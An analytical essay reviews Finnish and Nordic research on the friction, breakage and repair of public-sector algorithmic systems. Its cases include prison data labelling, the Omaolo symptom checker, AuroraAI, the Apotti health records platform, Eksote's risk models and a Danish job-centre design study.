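A later project with Metroc, a company that sells construction data, partly fills this gap. In *Prisoners in Finland are being employed as data labellers to improve accuracy*, Min quotes a prisoner nicknamed Robin, who found the work "boring" and did it to pass the time and earn money. Robin also learned what AI was and gained some rhythm in daily life. But the prison service chose how to pass on the questions and translated the answers, so Robin had little freedom to complain. Oğuz Alyanak, who studies AI labour at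 the Oxford Internet Institute, did not comment on the Finnish case but told Min that a strictly regulated workplace can also keep problems out of public view.

A Human Rights Watch researcher warned in *Wired* that companies might next send prisoners traumatic material to label. In *What if it doesn't go wrong when prisoners train AI?*, Lehtiniemi replied that existing rules would prevent this. He argued that tech companies cannot reshape a Finnish prison to their liking, and that critics who assume every AI project must turn out badly also assume that rules cannot work. He still wants the projects closely monitored.

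His reply is persuasive, but it relies on principles. Finnish law holds that loss of liberty is itself the punishment, and that prison conditions should resemble life outside as closely as possible. Officials call this the normality principle. This abstract principle protects people because it has legal force and staff who apply it. It also leaves the €4.62 open to dispute, since nobody outside would accept that as a normal wage. Pia Puolakka of the prison service told Min that the pay is fair because prisoners don't pay for rent or food. Research on friction can reveal this dispute, but settling it requires a view about what prisoners are owed.

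### The robot that needed help

Alastalo and Lehto, in *Frictions in Automating Routine Data Work*, provide a separate test of the concept of friction. They take it from Paul Edwards and Jo Bates, who study the time, energy and attention people spend moving data from one place to another. Ruckenstein takes it from Tsing, so agreement between the two studies does not come just from a shared source. Alastalo and Lehto followed a data team in one of Finland's 21 regional health and social care authorities for two and a half years, observing more than 70 meetings and conducting 15 interviews.

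In 2023 the authority bought a simple software robot to email healthcare staff every Sunday about errors in their patient records, which the state uses to allocate funding. Sometimes the robot stopped working, once for weeks before anyone noticed, and the team joked that it was on holiday. It was fairly easy to repair, but the team said the number of errors had not fallen much even when the emails went out.

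The emails said how many errors there were but did not link to the records, because the authority would not let an outside supplier's robot handle personal data. Staff therefore asked their colleagues where the mistakes were. One employee described having to act as the "robot's robot". Some doctors ignored the messages, and the team's supervisor eventually wrote a stern letter on the robot's behalf. Managers put no money into improvements because a new records system was coming. Yet they considered the robot fairly successful, because it had drawn attention to good record-keeping.

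Attention to friction revealed extra work, most of which a study limited to breakdowns would have missed. An ethics checklist might have missed it too, because the robot protected privacy and left every correction to a human. The study is limited, though, because it covers only one robot and its claim about errors comes from people who found the robot annoying.

Alastalo and Lehto also call one source of friction partly beneficial. The missing links irritated staff but kept patients' data away from an outside company. A person searching for a mistake would have felt no difference between this friction and friction caused by cost-cutting. The researchers could tell them apart only because they already thought patients' privacy was worth some trouble.

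### Omaolo and AuroraAI

Finland's Omaolo coronavirus symptom checker shows what principles can miss. It met the usual demands for consent and carried the European mark for approved medical devices, but left out Somali and other immigrant languages. In the workshop report by Ruckenstein and colleagues, Sonja Trifuljesko attributes the lack of public criticism to an ethics debate focused on autonomy and control over one's data. The controversy over Spain's symptom checkers fits her explanation, because it concerned pressure on people to hand over personal data.

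A defender of principles can reply that the fault lay in how people used them. Anna Jobin and colleagues surveyed 84 sets of AI guidelines in 2019 and found justice and fairness in 68. Anyone who had taken that principle seriously could have asked which languages patients spoke. Trifuljesko's case is therefore stronger against what people tend to pay attention to than against principles themselves. She also doesn't show that a Somali version would have reduced infections.

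The case is also awkward for Ruckenstein because she wants to learn from irritation, and here there was no public irritation. People who could not read the checker may have given up on it or never heard of it. Trifuljesko found the problem by comparing the list of languages with the infection figures and asking who was going without care.

In November 2023, ethicists, engineers and a finance ministry official met to discuss the lessons of AuroraAI, the Finnish government's plan to recommend services to citizens at turning points in their lives. They could not agree on what AuroraAI had been, according to *What we learned from AuroraAI*, a post for the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence by Santeri Räisänen, a technology researcher at the University of Helsinki. Aaro Tupasela, a sociologist, worried about a state that predicts citizens' needs and nudges them towards good choices. Niko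 Ruostetsaari of the ministry dismissed such criticism as "dystopian fantasy" based on early plans that did not match the technology eventually developed.

Räisänen concludes that there were at least three AuroraAIs. Ruostetsaari talked about one that could conceivably remind people to renew their passports, though it never did. The planning documents described a "digital twin", a model of each citizen built from personal data. The software that ran was an add-on to Zekki, a website where young people answer ten questions about their well-being. AuroraAI only recommended one service, outreach youth work, whatever they answered. The ministry put the cost at €10 million, and the system was due to go offline at the end of 2023.

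A principle such as respect for autonomy gives strong grounds for objecting to the digital twin but is barely relevant to a website that always makes the same suggestion. People therefore have to find out what a system does before they can judge it, which is the sort of work Ruckenstein recommends. But fieldwork among Zekki's users would have revealed almost nothing about the digital twin, because they never encountered it. The ethicists could object while it was still a plan, when objecting is easiest. Räisänen himself insists that abandoned plans remain part of a technology's politics.

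### What complaints cannot reveal

Some harms can't be felt by any one person, and some conflicts remain however closely researchers listen. This is a stronger argument for principles than the usual claim that guidelines are new and will improve.

Suppose software warns social workers about families likely to need help, and it is used on two groups of 100 families. In group A, 50 families will need help, and in group B, 20 will. The software seems fair because, in each group, it finds 80% of the families who will need help, and 80% of its warnings are correct. In group A it gives 50 warnings, 10 of them false, so it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 families who don't need help, or 20%. In group B it gives 20 warnings, 4 of them false, so it wrongly flags 4 of the 80 families who don't need help, or 5%. A family that doesn't need help is therefore four times as likely to come under suspicion in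 group A. As long as the groups differ in how many families need help and the predictions are imperfect, no adjustment can make all three of these rates equal across the groups.

A wrongly flagged family in either group would feel much the same anger, and neither could work out the difference between the groups without someone counting the cases. Someone must then choose which kind of equality matters more, and a sensible guideline can require the developer to make that choice and publish the reasons for it. Munn treats disagreement over the meaning of "fairness" as a sign that the principle is empty, but in this example people disagree because they have a real choice to make, and the principle requires them to face it.

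There are also real cases of unfelt harm. *Competing narratives in AI ethics* (Watson, Mökander and Floridi, 2024) cites a study that found racial bias in American health software affecting millions of people. Simulations suggested that correcting the bias would nearly triple the number of Black patients who received attention for chronic illnesses. Patients the software passed over would have had no reason to connect the missing help with an algorithm.

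Watson and colleagues want an ethics that is "principled but flexible". They accept that value judgements depend on context, and they want the people affected to help decide which errors are tolerable and to be able to give feedback and obtain redress. Ruckenstein could agree with nearly all of this, and fieldwork like hers could supply much of the feedback. But feedback is easiest to get from confident and experienced users, a weakness Feher also found in the book's interviews. A health service that relied on complaints would have learned little about Omaolo's missing languages. Without a prior commitment to equal access, it would have had no reason to ask Somali speakers.

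## Repairing algorithmic systems and the projects built on the agenda

Much of Ruckenstein's work since 2022 deals with what happens after people discover that an algorithmic system is flawed. If a symptom checker leaves some patients out, for example, someone has to translate it, work around it or withdraw it. Ruckenstein and her colleagues divide this stage into breakage, repair and renewal.

A breakage is a situation that reveals what a system depends on and where it is vulnerable. The researchers in REPAIR, a Finnish consortium that Ruckenstein leads, count lost trust as a breakage, as well as technical faults, so a benefits system that runs without errors could still be broken if applicants no longer trust its decisions. Repair means fixing, adjusting and compensating for systems that break or fit badly. It includes a clerk's phone call to a confused applicant as well as a programmer's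 new code. Renewal goes further and changes the arrangement that led to the problem, such as who does which task or what the system is for.

In the abstract of her April 2022 talk at Aalto University (FCAI, *CRAI-CIS Seminar*, 2022), Ruckenstein argues that the work humans do for machines gets too little attention. In her view, robust systems require organisations to acknowledge maintenance and repair and to divide labour sensibly between people and machines. Researchers can help by recording who fixes what. If they find that staff spend an hour a day correcting software, managers must either budget for that hour or change the software.

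*Repairing AI* (2025), an article in the journal *Critical AI*, gives repair a larger political role. It appeared after the United States had removed many of its rules for safe and fair AI, and before the EU's AI Act had brought much oversight or enforcement. The article treats regulation as one approach among many. People can also respond directly to a faulty system, through design changes and policy decisions, and use what they learn to inform later governance. Repair can therefore start before a legislature acts, but it still depends on the system's owner. An applicant who finds a fault in a benefits system cannot correct it unless the municipality cooperates, and may need a law to make it cooperate.

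### Apotti, a repair that created more work

Ruckenstein's fullest study of repair, *The Darker Qualities of Repair* (2025), concerns Apotti, a platform for health and social care records in the Helsinki region. The American company Epic supplied the core software, and a company owned by the hospital district and several municipalities adapted it. The first hospital began using it in November 2018. Apotti was meant as a repair, replacing older systems that its backers considered obsolete. Hundreds of health professionals helped to prepare it.

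In a 2021 survey that Ruckenstein cites, fewer than 10% of the region's physicians agreed that information systems helped improve the quality of care, down from 44% before Apotti. The managing director of the Apotti company had argued in October 2020 that the benefits might take years to appear. In March 2023, Ruckenstein's team held four workshops with 25 physicians, most of whom had used the platform for over a year, to find out whether things had improved.

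The physicians were still doing a lot of repair. To piece together a patient's history, they opened one small entry after another, looking for a cardiologist's instructions among notes about nappy changes. Ruckenstein calls this extra clicking "corrective clicks". They also rearranged the screen for new colleagues, hiding most of its twenty tabs because their unit used only four, and hoped that the next update would not undo the work. IT support could take a year to answer a request, and then ask questions that the request had already answered. Support often said that it could not change a feature because it belonged to Epic. Ruckenstein calls the small changes that did get through "cosmetic repair", and one physician compared them to scraping mould off a wall and painting over it.

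Of the 24 participants whose background answers were not lost to a technical glitch, 18 already had a negative view of Apotti and only one had a positive view. Ruckenstein tried to recruit supporters of the platform, but many who promised to come did not. The workshops are therefore good evidence of the kinds of extra work the platform creates, but not of how many doctors do it. Participants said they now saw seven patients a day instead of nine, but there were no official figures to support this. The survey is better evidence of widespread discontent, although it measured physicians' opinions, not patients' health.

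Apotti suggests that involving people early is not enough. Its developers had consulted users and held design workshops, yet the physicians still ended up working to meet the software's requirements because they lacked the power to change it later. A public buyer that wants to avoid this would need a contract that lets it alter features its staff find unworkable, and enough people to handle staff requests.

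Ruckenstein notes that health professionals who help introduce a system often become brokers between clinics and IT specialists, and take the blame when things go wrong. Her newer project, *Brokering algorithmic futures* (BROKERS), concerns this sort of role. According to Research.fi, the Research Council of Finland granted it €299,947 for 2025 and 2026. The researchers are identifying who needs to communicate, and how, while a system is being developed. They also want to build brokering into existing workflows. A good broker might have got Apotti's physicians an answer in weeks, but could not have given them rights over Epic's software.

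### Several projects with similar names

BROKERS follows a series of projects with easily confused names. Ruckenstein led the Helsinki project *Re-humanizing automated decision-making*, which was under way by her 2022 talk. Its description on Elsevier Pure lists cases ranging from credit scoring to predictive analytics in child welfare. The researchers examined what happens to people when organisations delegate responsibilities to machines, and hoped to find harms and benefits that others had missed.

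Martin Berg's network at Malmö University had almost the same name but was a separate project. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish research foundation, funded it to bring disciplines together. Its main question, according to Malmö University's project page, is how research and design can account for the people in ADM. The 2020 workshop on re-humanizing was part of another network, ADM Nordic.

*Reimagining public values in algorithmic futures* ran from September 2022 to September 2025, funded by CHANSE, a European programme for the humanities and social sciences. ERA-LEARN lists partners in Finland, Denmark, Slovenia, Belgium and Sweden, with Helsinki as coordinator. The partners returned to existing cases in insurance, healthcare, public infrastructure and activism to study how people choose between competing values in practice. This is a useful addition to research on friction, which can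 reveal a conflict between privacy and convenience without explaining how people settle it. The partners planned to develop new methods and frameworks for studying values.

REPAIR (*Valuable breakages: repair and renewal of algorithmic systems*) is also a collaboration with organisations that run such systems. Demos Helsinki's *Repair and renewal of algorithmic systems* lists the members as the think tank, the University of Helsinki, Tampere University and LUT University. They study how professionals build and judge "trustworthy" systems, and ask citizens and workers how they would improve these systems. Their cases include public health apps, cyber insurance, social work and the training of AI.

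Finland's Strategic Research Council funded REPAIR from October 2022 to September 2025, according to the Academy of Finland's *Funding decisions* (2022). The grants listed in Forskning.fi's *Valuable breakages* total about €2.7 million. The University of Helsinki lists a second funding period from October 2025 to September 2028, with €178,800 for one part of the consortium.

### Eksote's risk warnings

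The difficult decisions about the risk model at Eksote, a Finnish care district, came before anything broke. Eksote and the software company Avaintec announced the model in June 2018. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi list the six outcomes it was meant to predict: low grades, disciplinary measures at school, frequent absence, being taken into custody, psychiatric care and substance abuse. The model's 1,340 risk factors came from the records of maternity clinics, kindergartens, schools, health care and social services.

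The developers wanted an alarm to go off when a child's risks passed a threshold. The law ruled out such warnings about named children, so Eksote had only a list of factors and probabilities. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi doubt that such a list adds much to ordinary statistics or to an experienced social worker's intuition. Problems may follow neglected hygiene and missed appointments, but often they don't.

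In October 2019 the technology company Fujitsu announced another model for Eksote, for young adults at risk of social exclusion. Fujitsu said in a press release that the model identified about 90% of those susceptible. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many other people the model flags. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 young adults will become excluded, and the model identifies 45 of them. If it also flags a fifth of the remaining 950, it produces 190 false warnings, and only 45 of its 235 warnings, or 19%, are correct. A social worker who knew only the 90% figure would trust each warning too much.

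Eksote also looked for a way around the legal obstacle. In the 2020 workshop report by Ruckenstein and colleagues, Lehtiniemi describes a system under development that would show warnings only about existing clients who had given explicit consent. This might satisfy the law, but a parent who needs a social worker's help may not feel free to refuse.

Lehtiniemi left open whether staff would ignore the warnings or feel bound by them. His later research examines what people in social work expect from AI. *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems* (Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala, 2025) cites this research when it argues that rigid expectations of AI can shape what an organisation considers broken. A district that owns a prediction model may decide that its problem is finding families too late, even if it really has too few staff to help the families it has already found. This is a reason to ask social workers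 what they need before building the tool, but it doesn't show how they treat an actual warning.

### What Danish caseworkers wanted from an algorithm

Naja Holten Møller of the University of Copenhagen and her colleagues began with caseworkers. Their study, which she also presented in the workshop report, took place at the job centre of a Danish municipality with about 69,000 residents, 5,655 of whom were unemployed in 2019. National authorities were already experimenting with algorithms that predicted individual risk in job placement. Møller's team wanted to learn what caseworkers would consider valuable.

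The researchers observed the office and interviewed caseworkers nine times, then held three design workshops in 2018 and 2019. In the workshops, participants examined data on 16,000 currently and formerly unemployed people and negotiated a "value metric", an agreed measure of what the algorithm should achieve. The caseworkers' union and the municipalities' national organisation observed the project. Møller also drew on 84 hours of earlier fieldwork in another municipality.

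She reports that the process led to "a rather different notion of value" from the one behind the national experiments. The team was designing a software component that shows caseworkers the legal routes through a case. If the law requires a municipality to acknowledge a notification within a certain number of days, the software can represent that duty as an activity and assign it to a role. It could also predict when the office is likely to fall behind, so that managers can plan.

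Predicting delay puts the office under scrutiny instead of the unemployed person. A wrong prediction might lead a manager to move staff unnecessarily, which is much less harmful than wrongly labelling a jobseeker as unlikely to find work. The people who choose what an algorithm predicts therefore strongly influence who bears its mistakes.

The case is still limited evidence for participation. Møller hoped to include all stakeholders, but the workshops she describes were for caseworkers, who may not want software to judge their own performance and may want different things from the unemployed. She describes a design process and possible uses, not the results of a finished tool. The study supports the claim that caseworkers can change the question a development team tries to answer, but it provides no evidence on whether anyone found a job sooner.

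### Which changes are on record

The documented improvements to systems are small. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi report that technical upgrades improved the Suomi24 forum after its wrongful removals. In the Apotti workshops, a physician said that one of the proposals his or her unit had made two years earlier had finally succeeded. The platform now fills in a long location code that the doctors used to enter on every death certificate. The forum's operators made the first change and the physicians asked for the second. The researchers usefully recorded both changes, but their research did not cause them.

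Existing law stopped the individual alerts at Eksote. The Finnish researchers explained the restriction and questioned the model's usefulness.

REPAIR has mostly produced publications and events. Its *Digitaalisen yhteiskunnan korjausopas*, a guide to repairing digital society, came out in April 2025. Demos Helsinki describes it as using six research cases and two operating models to examine breakages, their repair and what people can learn from them. The project's events page, *Tapahtumat*, announces a launch for the guide in May 2025, a seminar at the benefits agency Kela two weeks later, and a "repair day" with a fair that September. These events put researchers in touch with people who can change public systems, but they are not themselves changes to systems or rules. The only budget that clearly grew was for research.

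Publications may take years to influence an agency, and officials who use an idea do not always credit its source. The second funding period gives REPAIR time to document such effects. Convincing evidence would show which procedure harmed people, what research exposed it, and what the agency then changed.

### When to stop repairing

Skilled repair can keep a bad system running. Kevin Carillon observed this at a public service media organisation, in a study that Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala summarise. When the organisation's recommendation software broke down, staff patched the fault but deliberately left the root cause unfixed, which kept the software running and its workings obscure.

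Marta Choroszewicz and Antti Rannisto found something similar in a public-sector team working on a generative AI tool. The University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration even when AI tools fail* reports that the team treated setbacks as learning, even though it could not make the tool accurate and consistent. The team shifted its attention from the tool's limits to the changes that users and the organisation would have to make. A team that took "breakage, repair and renewal" as its motto could easily do the same, because it would see every failure as a step towards renewal.

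Ruckenstein accepts that some systems may be beyond repair, especially if they conflict with values such as privacy or equity. She also recommends "reflexive repair", a term from the sociologists Christopher Henke and Benjamin Sims, which means stepping back from individual faults to ask who benefits from a system and who bears its burdens. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala add the political theorist Langdon Winner's suggestion that people should sometimes refuse to repair a technology, to see how it has shaped their lives and whether they want it back.

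These ideas permit scrapping a system but do not specify when to do it. An organisation could decide in advance how poor the results must be before it withdraws a tool, and give that decision to someone whose career does not depend on the project. Some tools are also easier to withdraw than others. Eksote could easily abandon its alarm because social workers were already doing their jobs without one. Apotti is harder to withdraw because it contains the records that hospitals use every day, and even physicians who missed the older systems called them clumsy. Refusing a system is therefore most practical before daily work depends on it. Keeping a system can also cause problems. One Apotti user was considering leaving a medical specialty for private general practice to get away from the platform.

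### Outside the Nordic countries

Nordic conditions may also make repair look easier than it is. According to the Research Council of Finland's *Valuable breakages*, REPAIR's guidance is meant to serve the "key values of Nordic welfare societies", namely equality, openness, autonomy and participation. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi note that Finns have high general trust in the state and are unlikely to object to timely public services as such. Møller says the openness of the job centre and her industry partners was instrumental to her study. An agency that treats staff complaints as disloyalty would be unlikely to let researchers hold three workshops about them.

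Apotti shows that some faults depend on the setting. Epic developed its software mainly for American, insurance-based healthcare, so some of the documentation it requires is irrelevant in Finland's tax-funded system. The same documentation may be useful in an American hospital that has to bill insurers. The trouble with support requests is more likely to occur elsewhere than the irrelevant documentation, because any hospital can have software that only a distant supplier can change.

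REPAIR's members have begun to study other countries' experience. In *Beyond Digital Optimism*, Singh, van Gerven and Salmi (2025) describe the Kela seminar, held as Finland began an ambitious benefits reform. The seminar examined over a decade of experience with Universal Credit, Britain's similarly ambitious digital benefits system. They treat the British case as both a warning and a source of practical lessons. *Beyond failures*, a panel at the CPDP conference, compared efforts to repair AI in Finland, the Netherlands and Italy. Such comparisons can identify shared problems, but they do not test whether a Finnish remedy works where people distrust the state.

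High trust can also hinder repair. People who assume that an authority has good reasons for its decisions may not report a mistake, and a more suspicious public might notice it sooner. But suspicious people also need somewhere to complain and an official who can act, and a country where few people trust the government may have neither.
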